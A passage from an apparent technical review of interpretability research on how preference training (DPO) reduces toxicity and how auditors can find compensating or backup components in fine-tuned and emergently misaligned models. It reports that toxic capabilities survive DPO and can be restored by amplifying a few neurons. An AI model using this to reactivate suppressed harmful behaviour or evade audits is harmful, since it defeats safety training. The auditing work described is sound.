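A few heads can evidently carry much of the effect of fine-tuning, even when training has altered nearly every weight matrix. But these heads may collect signals from many altered components, so a large reversal doesn't mean that they contain most of the relevant changes. It also doesn't rule out compensation, without which the reversal might have been even larger.

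Behaviour that remains after a replacement also does not show that compensation occurred. Haseeb and Tahir's search excluded every MLP neuron and all the heads in the last 13 layers. Fine-tuning had changed those parts too, so they could account for the remaining misaligned answers.

Suppose five heads directly account for 80% of a change in preference. If an auditor replaces them and later components restore a quarter of what this removes, the replacement reverses 60% of the change and leaves 40%. The result is the same if the heads directly account for only 60% and later components don't compensate. Replacing more heads might reduce the remainder in either case.

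To separate the two cases, an auditor could use a pair of fixed answers, as Haseeb and Tahir did for their preference measure. The auditor would replace the five heads' outputs with their base outputs and record how much each later component's support for the misaligned answer changes, then repeat the replacement while holding the components that became more supportive at their original fine-tuned outputs. If the preference fell by 80% instead of 60%, those components had been compensating. If it still fell by 60%, the remaining preference probably came from parts of the model that already supported the misaligned answer.

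Fixed answers are important for this test because, when a model writes freely, one changed word alters the text that follows. The auditor then no longer has matching outputs to hold the later components to. Holding all the later components fixed would block any influence that the five heads normally have through later layers, which could make the heads look less important than they are.

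## How preference training reduced toxicity: two accounts

Preference training can make a language model much less likely to write insults and obscenities. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues traced this effect in GPT-2 medium to a few neurons that had become less active. A 2025 study co-authored by Lee revised this account. Giving those neurons their post-training activations in the base model reproduced about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and between 2.5% and 16.5% of it in three larger models.

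### Direct preference optimisation

Both studies trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives it from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward *r* without moving far from a frozen reference model, normally the base model. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, the best model for this goal is

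π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where β sets how strongly the goal penalises movement and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The *Z*(*x*) term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. This means that training needs only the two models' probabilities. With *y*₊ as the preferred answer, *y*₋ as the other and π_θ as the model in training, DPO minimises

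loss = −log σ(β log[π_θ(*y*₊|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log[π_θ(*y*₋|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₋|*x*)])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). At the start of training, the two models are identical and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the harmless answer becomes twice as likely and the toxic one half as likely, the bracket equals β log 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

### A detour around toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) began by looking for the neurons that make GPT-2 medium toxic. Each neuron has a key vector and a value vector *v*. Its activation *m* depends on how closely the residual stream matches the key vector, and the neuron adds *m* times *v* to the residual stream.

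The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the final layer's residual stream, on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They found that many of the value vectors closest to the probe's direction promote swear words or insults. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the base model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a scaled copy of one toxic value vector from the last layer lowered the score to 0.305, and DPO lowered it to 0.208.

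DPO reduced toxicity while barely changing the weights. The value vectors of the toxic neurons stayed almost the same, but the neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop in activity to small changes across the earlier layers, which add up to an offset that moves the residual stream away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons.

The earlier value vectors mostly moved in the opposite direction to this offset, but they still contributed to it. GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, so they add their value vectors to the residual stream with the sign reversed. If training moves a value vector by −1 along the offset and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the stream moves by +0.1. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO discourages the model from moving far from the reference model.

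To show that the model could still produce toxic text, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about the base model's level. In Llama-2-7B, whose neurons also have gates that can block their output, DPO seemed to turn the toxic neurons off instead of bypassing them. Toxicity was 0.359 before DPO and 0.138 after. Reopening eight gates raised it to 0.217, restoring only 36% of what training had removed. The most successful alternative, tripling the other input to the toxic neurons, restored 48%.

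These experiments are good evidence that DPO left the model able to produce toxic text. They are weaker evidence that reduced activation of toxic neurons explains the drop in toxicity, because a neuron can cause toxicity when strongly activated without being the reason DPO reduced it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, found that just doubling the seven key vectors in GPT-2 raised toxicity to 0.487, above the base model's level, so the intervention did more than undo the training.

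### Measuring the toxic neurons' share

If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, turning off those neurons in the base model should have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues set the activations of the 100 most toxic-aligned neurons in GPT-2 to zero, which lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.403. Zeroing 1,000 neurons lowered it only to 0.436.

The reason is that many of these neurons have negative activations and so write against the toxic direction. Zeroing them removes this benefit. When the researchers zeroed only neurons with positive activations, toxicity fell to 0.319 with 2,000 neurons, still well above the 0.208 that DPO achieved. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

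Zeroing a neuron is a more drastic change than DPO made, so the researchers also used a form of component replacement. The expanded study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025), applied it to four models. For each neuron, the researchers averaged its activation after DPO over all 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt, then ran the base model with the chosen neurons fixed at these averages. The table shows the results for the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched the toxicity probe. GPT-2's scores differ from those above because the 2025 study used a different toxicity classifier.

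| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Base model with 256 neurons replaced | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

For Llama, replacing the neurons lowered toxicity by 0.496 − 0.488 = 0.008, while DPO lowered it by 0.496 − 0.241 = 0.255. The neurons' share of DPO's reduction is therefore 0.008/0.255, or 3.1%. A difference of 0.008 could easily be noise, so the true share might be zero. The Mistral share is also uncertain, because the paper gives DPO's score as 0.191 in one place and 0.221 in another. Using 0.221 would make the share 18.2%.

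Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, which counted a neuron as toxic only if at least one of the ten tokens closest to its value vector was toxic. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2, 7 in Llama, 3 in Gemma and 14 in Mistral, which accounted for 19.7%, 2.0%, 0.4% and 0.6% of the reduction, respectively. Lee and colleagues' account therefore does much better in GPT-2, the model for which they developed it, than in the larger models. In GPT-2, 59 of about 98,000 neurons reproduce about a fifth of the effect.

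### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron wrote in the toxic direction after training. With *W* as the probe's direction, neuron *i*'s contribution is

Δᵢ = (*m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ before DPO − *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ after DPO) · *W*/‖*W*‖

A positive Δ means the neuron writes less toxicity than before. Δ was positive for 58% of neurons in GPT-2 and 52% to 53% in the other models. The remaining neurons wrote more toxicity.

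The researchers divided the neurons with a positive Δ into four groups by whether each neuron's value vector points with or against the probe and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO.

| Group | Value vector | Activation before DPO | How it reduces toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | With the probe | Positive | Its activation falls, so it writes less toxicity |
| TN | With the probe | Negative | Its activation falls further, so it writes more against toxicity |
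| AP | Against the probe | Positive | Its activation rises, so it writes more against toxicity |
| AN | Against the probe | Negative | Its activation rises toward zero, so it writes less toxicity |

AN is the least intuitive group. Suppose a value vector has a component of −2 along the probe and the neuron's activation is −0.1. The neuron writes +0.2 in the toxic direction, even though its value vector points the other way. If DPO raises the activation to −0.05, the neuron writes only +0.1. Lee and colleagues' account covers only TP, which makes up 6.9% of the toxicity-reducing neurons in GPT-2, while AN makes up 50.9%.

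Yang and colleagues then replaced the groups' activations in the base model, adding one group at a time.

| Groups replaced | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Share of DPO's reduction, all four | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

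Replacing all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. The groups exclude every neuron that DPO moved toward greater toxicity, so the replacement makes only the changes that reduce it. Replacing only the excluded neurons raised toxicity in all four models, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2.

In Llama and Gemma, replacing activations in the four groups reduced toxicity slightly less than DPO did, even without these opposing neurons. This may be because DPO also changed attention heads, which the replacement does not change, or because the replacement uses average activations. Yang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that using each prompt's own activations would imitate DPO better but would have taken too much computation. Fixing a neuron at an average also stops it from responding to the prompt, which may itself reduce toxicity or harm the text. Fixing the same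 neurons at their pre-DPO averages would show how much of the effect comes from fixing them alone.

The large opposing changes also make percentages hard to interpret, because they depend on the denominator. The 2024 paper reports that TP neurons in GPT-2 supplied 31.8% of the toxicity reduction, measured as a share of 48.0, the sum of all the positive Δs. Neurons with negative Δs added back 40.8, so the net reduction was only 7.2. TP neurons contributed about 15.3, which is less than a third of the 48.0 but more than twice the net reduction.

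A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the four groups by the direction each neuron's activation had moved. In all four models, the change in a neuron's activation had almost no correlation with how well its value vector matched the probe, and Yang and colleagues describe the changes as largely random. Random changes would move about half the neurons in the direction that lowers toxicity. Selecting that half and replacing its activations could therefore lower toxicity even if training had not lowered it through those neurons.

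The researchers could test this with a control that adds random changes of the same size to the base model's activations, selects the neurons that now write less toxicity, and replaces only those. If toxicity fell nearly as far, the success of the four groups would be weak evidence about how DPO works.

Yang and colleagues also tested an editing method that uses no activations from after DPO. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity, and this matched or beat DPO in all four models. The result makes a distributed explanation plausible, because it shows that many tiny, coordinated changes can be enough to reduce toxicity. But such changes would probably work whether or not DPO had made them, so their success doesn't establish that DPO reduced toxicity this way.

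### Spread, compensation or the wrong neurons

The low shares for the 256 neurons rule out the simplest version of the original account, in which quieting the most toxic-aligned neurons as much as DPO did would be enough to reproduce DPO's effect. There are at least three possible reasons for the low shares: the change may be spread over many more neurons, other components may have compensated for the replaced ones, or the researchers may have picked the wrong 256.

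The choice of neurons clearly matters. In Mistral, replacing 256 neurons lowered toxicity to 0.455, while replacing the whole TP group of about 70,000 only lowered it to 0.502. Selecting neurons by their alignment with the probe doesn't take into account how active they are or how much training changed them. It also tends to pick neurons that write toxicity directly, and could miss an early neuron that works by activating later ones. The 256 neurons with the largest Δ, or the largest measured effect, might account for much more of the reduction.

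Compensation is also possible, because the replacement measures a total effect. If later components compensated for the toxic neurons' lower activation, those neurons' direct contribution would be larger than the measured 3.1% in Llama or 23.9% in GPT-2.

The neurons that moved the other way may have been compensating for changes elsewhere in the model. Yang and colleagues see them as part of a balance that DPO strikes between opposing effects. But they measured these neurons with the whole trained model running, so a later neuron might write more toxicity only because earlier layers now write less. This would resemble the reduced erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in Chinchilla's late MLP layers. Some of the 40.8 that neurons added back in GPT-2 could be compensation. Researchers could test this by suppressing the toxic neurons in the base model and checking whether the same later neurons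 move in the same way.

The 2024 paper also has results for each group alone, which show that the groups interact. In GPT-2, replacing TP lowered toxicity by 0.118, AN by 0.043 and TN by 0.040, while replacing AP raised it by 0.002. These effects add up to a reduction of 0.199, but replacing all four groups together lowered toxicity by 0.339. Adding AP to the other three groups lowered toxicity by a further 0.079, even though replacing AP alone had almost no effect.

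Redundancy or compensation could produce this excess, but so could a change spread across the groups, combined with a threshold. Suppose a swear word's logit is 1.0 higher than the next-best token's, and replacing each of the four groups lowers this lead by 0.3. If the model always picks the top token, replacing any one group leaves the text unchanged, while replacing all four removes the swear word. The joint effect on the text exceeds the sum of the individual effects even though the effects on the logits add. A toxicity score for generated text therefore can't distinguish these explanations.

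### Later evidence

*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) also found that silencing toxic neurons has little effect, although it studied toxicity in general rather than how DPO reduces it. Strengthening toxic value vectors quickly raised toxicity, while suppressing them lowered it by less than 0.08. Suppressing more of them sometimes made toxicity rebound. The rebound could be compensation, but Yang and colleagues saw a similar one in GPT-2 when they zeroed neurons whose negative activations had been holding toxicity down.

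*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) favours a redundancy explanation. It found that suppressing toxic vectors had only a minimal effect, and argues that combinations of the remaining vectors can still produce toxic content, so removing toxicity requires removing a whole set of directions. This would explain why toxicity survives, but its survival doesn't show whether the other vectors were already contributing before the suppression or only began to afterwards.

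*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) gives more direct evidence that DPO's changes are spread out. It compared DPO with a new method for removing toxicity. The new method mostly changed the model's internal representations of toxic tokens in deeper layers, while DPO made smaller changes across more tokens and layers. Both accounts are consistent with spread-out weight changes, since Lee and colleagues also found tiny changes throughout the network. The accounts differ over whether those changes work mainly by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons.

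The claim that the old ability survives has held up better. Yang and colleagues agree, describing harmful capabilities after DPO as only thinly masked. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used probes to choose the preferred answers for DPO, which lowered toxicity from 0.23 to about 0.14 or 0.15. Afterwards, newly trained probes could still recognise toxicity very well from the model's internal states. This is only indirect evidence that the ability survives, because a model can represent the difference between toxic and harmless text without being likely to write toxic text.

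*MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO more simply, as a roughly constant shift of the final hidden state along one direction. Such a shift could be the sum of thousands of small changes in neurons, so it is compatible with the distributed account. It also resembles the offset that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2. But the paper's derivation applies to a choice between two particular tokens, and *MetaSteer* acknowledges that different pairs need not share a direction.

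### Separating the explanations

The fixed-answer test suggested for emergent misalignment would also work here. To see whether compensation hides part of the 256 neurons' effect, researchers could replace the neurons in the base model twice, once with the responding components free to change and once with them held at their original outputs. They could then compare how far the model's preference for toxic continuations over harmless ones falls in each case.

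If compensation were small, researchers could rank neurons by their measured effects and replace more and more of them. If a few hundred neurons reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity, the original 256 would have been a poor choice. If the reduction instead grew slowly over tens of thousands of neurons, it would be spread widely across the network.

Researchers should also run the replacement in the other direction, by restoring the toxic neurons' original activations in the model trained with DPO. This would show how much of the reduction in toxicity depends on suppressing those neurons. Multiplying their key vectors by ten showed only that they can bring toxicity back.

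## Testing components together

Replacing four groups of neurons together lowered toxicity in GPT-2 by 0.140 more than the sum of the separate reductions. This excess is an interaction. For two components *a* and *b*, with Δ as the fall in output after a removal,

*I*(*a*, *b*) = Δ(*a*, *b*) − Δ(*a*) − Δ(*b*)

In the toy network min(1, *a* + *b*), with both components at 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Geneticists make much the same comparison between a double mutant and two single mutants.

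The table gives the interaction for the arrangements described earlier and for a counterweight. In the counterweight row, the output is *a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.4 × *a*, so the intact output is 0.6.

| Arrangement | Δ(*a*) | Δ(*b*) | Δ(*a*, *b*) | *I*(*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lossy dormant backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
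| Mere spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both components needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Counterweight | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A positive interaction can therefore come from either a backup or the counterweight. The counterweight produces one because removing it has an effect only while the component it opposes is present. Its Δ(*b*) is negative, which distinguishes it from a backup.

The signs reverse if the auditor inserts components into a model that lacks the behaviour. Inserting either member of a redundant pair then produces the full effect, and inserting both adds nothing further, so the interaction is −1.

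### Testing every subset

Pairs aren't always enough. In min(1, *a* + *b* + *c*), with all three components at 1, the output survives the loss of any two. Every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. Only the three-way interaction reveals the arrangement:

*I*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = Δ(*a*, *b*, *c*) − [Δ(*a*, *b*) + Δ(*a*, *c*) + Δ(*b*, *c*)] + [Δ(*a*) + Δ(*b*) + Δ(*c*)] = 1 − 0 + 0 = 1

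The number of possible tests grows very quickly with the number of components tested together. The 368 heads that Haseeb and Tahir scored in their misaligned models form 67,528 pairs, 8.2 million groups of three and about 55 billion groups of five. An auditor can test every combination only after narrowing the list to a dozen or so candidates, as Yavuz did with twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets.

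Strong interactions were rare in those groups. For the questions about capital cities, no pair of neurons departed noticeably from additivity. For the two-step questions, 4 of 726 pairs did in Qwen, 7 of 726 in Llama and 11 of 660 in Gemma. These experiments were fairly noisy, so they could have missed small interactions. They were also very unlikely to find a dormant backup, because Yavuz chose six neurons for their measured effect when changed alone and six for their estimated effect, and a fully dormant backup scores zero on both.

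The subsets are more useful for showing how much of a group an intervention needs to change. On the Lion King question, overwriting four of the twelve neurons was enough to make Qwen prefer Simba to Scar, while Llama needed eight and Gemma seven. On some other questions, one neuron was enough. In 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, there were two non-overlapping subsets that could each flip the preference. This was true in only 4 of the 13 cases where the right answer led by more. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logit margin and did not test them on answers written by the model.

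An exhaustive test can also measure the wrong thing. The twelve neurons for capital cities passed most of the checks an auditor would think of, even though they carried a nearly constant signal. Zeroing them also cut the margin on ten new questions by 24%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Only replacing their values with those from other capital questions revealed the problem, because the values typically varied by just 0.12 between questions, around a typical size of 2.53.

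In the two-step questions, by contrast, swapping in values from an unrelated question removed a median of 85% to 92% of the margin, so those neurons seem to carry something specific to the question. Swapping in values from other inputs takes little compute, and here it distinguished the two kinds of group when a comparison with random neurons did not.

### Removing the known components first

Conditional co-ablation avoids testing every combination by starting from components that the auditor has already identified. Call this primary set *S*. The auditor removes each other component *u* twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost *S*, and ranks the components by how much their effect has grown. If the effect is a single number such as the fall in margin, the growth is

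[Δ(*S*, *u*) − Δ(*S*)] − Δ(*u*)

This is the pairwise interaction with *S* treated as one component, and it includes every higher-order interaction between *u* and members of *S*. In the network min(1, *a* + *b* + *c*), for instance, removing *a* and *b* first gives *c* a growth of 1, even though every pairwise interaction is zero. The procedure takes about twice as many tests as there are candidates. For GPT-2 small, with three primary heads and 141 others, that is 283 ablation runs over the prompts, which took a few seconds. The same procedure took six minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

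The method's developers measure effects on the whole output instead of a single margin. They calculate the variance of the changes in every token's logit, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. The auditor therefore doesn't need to specify a right answer. But variance has no sign, so a head that switched from opposing an answer to supporting it just as strongly would show no growth.

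A theorem explains why the auditor has to remove *S*. Let *q* be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, and let the output be

*y* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose *b* and an unused component *n* both have activation 1. In the intact model, *q* = 1 and the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*, so removing *b* changes nothing and its gradient is zero. The same is true of *n*. Because the two components have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, no score based on these measurements can separate them. After *S* is removed, the output equals *b*, so removing *b* lowers it by 1, while removing *n* still has no effect.

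The backup in this example is active all along, but the rest of the network doesn't use its output. An auditor who looks for backups among inactive components would miss it.

However, the theorem covers only scores that consider one component at a time. An auditor can also look for components that behave like the primary ones. One such method ranked heads in the intact GPT-2 small by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers. It identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did. Those backups aren't fully dormant, so the theorem's worst case doesn't apply to them.

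### How well the search works in GPT-2

GPT-2's backup name movers are a natural test because Wang and colleagues had already identified eight of them. On the prompts in this experiment, the intact model gave the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong name.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
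| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers reduces the margin by only about a ninth. Removing both the name movers and the backups reduces it by half, nearly twice the sum of the eleven separate effects. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For random sets of the same size, the effects roughly added up.

The developers scored each ranking by the probability that a documented backup ranks above a head that isn't one, so guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model scored 0.603, and ranking them by their effect after the name movers were removed scored 0.758. Comparing the two states identifies the backups, since a head with a large effect after the removal may have had the same effect before.

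Even with a score of 0.941, the ranking has many errors near the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the first eight heads, and about six were among the first twenty. Some of the other heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't document. When the developers removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups.

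The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. The developers therefore drew up a second list from the intact model, using heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on it, compared with 0.444 for single removals.

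The results depend heavily on removing the right heads first. The developers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. With these groups as the primary set, the average score was 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Leaving out some of the right heads did little harm, since a single name mover still scored 0.94. Adding wrong heads did more harm. One unrelated head reduced the score to 0.92, and four reduced it to 0.74. An auditor with a doubtful candidate for the primary set should probably leave it out.

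Normalisation doesn't explain the growth either. Holding the normalisation factors at their intact values raised the score to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. The developers also weakened the name movers by a quarter at a time, a finer test than removing them one by one. The average damage from removing a backup rose in nearly equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.104. This is evidence against a threshold shared by all eight heads, though an average over heads and prompts could hide abrupt changes in some of them.

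### Weaker evidence from other models

No other model has a catalogue of backups to check against, so the developers used a different test on eight models, ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. They took the four strongest induction heads in each model as the primary set and used the method to choose ten more heads. In all eight models, removing these ten along with the primary set did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage to the model's ability to continue repeated sequences as removing ten random heads did.

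I find this result much less convincing than the one for GPT-2. Ten random heads are an easy standard to beat, and heads that already mattered in the intact model would also beat it. Removing the ten heads with the largest individual effects did more damage than removing the method's choices in three of the eight models, and removing heads chosen by a gradient method did slightly more on average. The test shows that the method finds heads that matter after the removal, but not that they were backups for what was removed.

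A more direct test compared the ranking with how much repair each head did. The developers measured repair by removing the primary set and then holding a head at its normal output. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve combinations of prompts and primary sets, but the average correlation was only 0.12. A high rank is therefore a reason to test a head, but an auditor should not draw conclusions about the head from its rank alone.

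### A search that found no backup

Backups may also be absent. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how GPT-2 small and three larger models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person, as in "The bridge was inspected by the", or a thing such as a storm, as in "The bridge was flooded by the". They measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred nouns for things.

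They searched each model for connections that could carry this difference, and kept the smallest set that restored at least 85% of it. These sets contained about 2% to 13% of all connections. Within them, a small core was indispensable. Giving the top 20 connections the values they have in the contrasting sentence left less than 6% of the difference, while the most damaging of the other sets of 20 they tried left 58%.

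Then they looked for a backup by excluding the whole circuit and searching again in what remained. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they excluded only the top 20 connections, the best one restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

This is good evidence that the behaviour has no second, independent route like the one in the toy network, but weaker evidence that particular components have no backups. One of the most important connections in all four models runs from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer, and it seems to carry information about the verb. Removing such an early connection would also disable any later backup that uses that information. Similarly, removing the early heads that guide GPT-2's name movers would deprive the backup name movers of the same guidance, so a search could easily miss them.

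The replacement values make recovery harder too, because they carry the contrasting sentence's signal that the verb calls for a thing. A backup would have to overcome that signal as well as replace the missing one. Punzo and colleagues also acknowledge that their search could have missed redundancy spread over a much larger set of connections.

### Damage to one behaviour or to everything

Removing more components makes the model more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. In the GPT-2 experiments, removing the name movers and the documented backups left the model preferring the right name on 71% of prompts. Removing the name movers and eight heads chosen by a gradient method left it at 18%. None of those eight heads was a documented backup, and the second removal disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as the first did, so the larger drop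 may reflect general damage to the model rather than the loss of better backups.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this problem across six tasks and five models. The tasks included addition, logic, the Mary-and-John sentences and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top 10% of components, counting each head and each whole MLP layer as one. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then measured two properties:

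- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and mix of components, as a share of the intact accuracy.
- Specificity is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

Most of these circuits were necessary but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced performance by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different method of choosing components. The circuits share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were whole MLP layers. Beating a random set is therefore weak evidence that a group of components performs a particular task, because the group may contain components that every task needs.

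Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, or 26.8 points more with the other method. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. An auditor who chooses neurons from a handful of prompts could find a set that works well on those prompts but misses most of what the model uses on others. The accuracy figures are also averages, and for the Mary-and-John sentences, removing the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy at all.

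Li and Subramani set components to zero, which removes everything they do. An auditor of fine-tuning can instead replace a component's outputs with the base model's, which removes only what training changed. Because the base model could already handle ordinary tasks, reverting a shared MLP layer should do less general harm than deleting it. But a mixture of base and fine-tuned outputs is a state that neither model produces on its own, so the auditor still needs to check unrelated abilities.

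Repeating the search helps show which components it finds reliably. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran their search three times for each kind of input and recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This worked for their copying task, but it could fail when components are interchangeable. If a search picks one of three redundant heads at random each time, each head appears in about a third of the runs and a majority rule discards all three. An auditor looking for redundancy should keep components that appear in only some runs as candidates for joint tests.

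An incomplete circuit can look complete if the scoring includes connections that the auditor never identified. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections that the search had chosen, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### A proposed protocol for a fine-tuned model

To use conditional co-ablation on fine-tuning, an auditor first needs a primary set of components. Removing components one at a time won't identify this set if each has a complete backup. The auditor can instead insert fine-tuned components into the base model, which lacks any backup that fine-tuning created.

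The other obstacle is that most of these experiments measured a choice between single tokens or short answers, but fine-tuning often changes whole replies. An auditor can again use a pair of fixed answers, one typical of each model, and save freely written answers for a final check.

The proposed procedure below combines these tests and uses invented numbers. The margin is the log-probability of the fine-tuned model's typical answer minus the log-probability of the base model's typical answer. Suppose fine-tuning raised the margin by 2.0. "Reverting" a component means replacing its output with its output in the base model on the same text.

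1. **Choose the primary set.** Insert each fine-tuned head into the base model and keep the few that raise the margin most. Suppose there are three, called *S*. Insertion misses heads that work only in combination, so also test the heads whose reversion lowers the margin most, and leave out doubtful ones.
2. **Revert the set.** Revert all of *S* in the fine-tuned model. Suppose the margin falls by 0.9, which leaves 1.1 of the change unexplained.
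3. **Look for growth.** Revert every other head alone and then together with *S*, and calculate the growth in its effect.
4. **Hold the heads that stand out.** Revert *S* again while keeping one of these heads at its original fine-tuned output, so that it can't respond.

The table shows three heads that an auditor might find.

| Head | Fall when reverted alone | Fall when reverted with *S* | Growth | Fall from reverting *S* while holding the head |
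|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| E | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| F | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

For D, the growth is 1.5 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.5. Holding D fixed increases the fall from 0.9 to 1.4, so D had been compensating for 0.5 of the loss. D is a backup that already contributed a little beforehand. If holding D fixed had made no difference, D couldn't have been responding, and redundancy or a limit on the combined effect would better explain the growth.

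E is an independent contributor. It accounts for part of what remained after the reversion of *S*, with no compensation involved.

F grew as much as D and gives the same result when held, but reverting F alone raises the margin. F is a counterweight that training strengthened along with *S*. An auditor who looked only at growth would have mistaken it for a backup.

The heads in *S* directly contribute 1.9 to the margin, which is how much it would fall if the auditor reverted *S* while holding D and F fixed. In normal use, F cancels 0.5 of this contribution. Reverting *S*, D, E and F together lowers the margin by 1.9 + 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, which leaves only 0.1 of the change unexplained.

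5. **Search again.** Add D to *S* and repeat the search, since a second backup may respond only when D is gone too. Stop when no head shows more growth than it does after the reversion of a wrong set that lowers the margin equally.
6. **Try to break the result.** Repeat the reversions on new prompts, with random heads from the same layers, and with base-model outputs taken from other prompts. Test abilities that fine-tuning wasn't meant to change. If D's growth also appears after the reversion of a wrong set, D isn't a backup for *S* in particular.
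7. **Let the model write.** Revert the full set while the model answers freely, and compare its answers with those of both original models.

For 368 heads, the first round takes about 1,100 runs over the prompts, and each further round takes fewer than 400 because the auditor can reuse the single-head results. Including MLP neurons would require many times more runs. An auditor could screen them first with gradients, calculated once in the fine-tuned model and once after reverting *S*. In GPT-2, the difference between two such gradient scores identified the backup heads almost as well as the full procedure, scoring 0.938 compared with 0.941.
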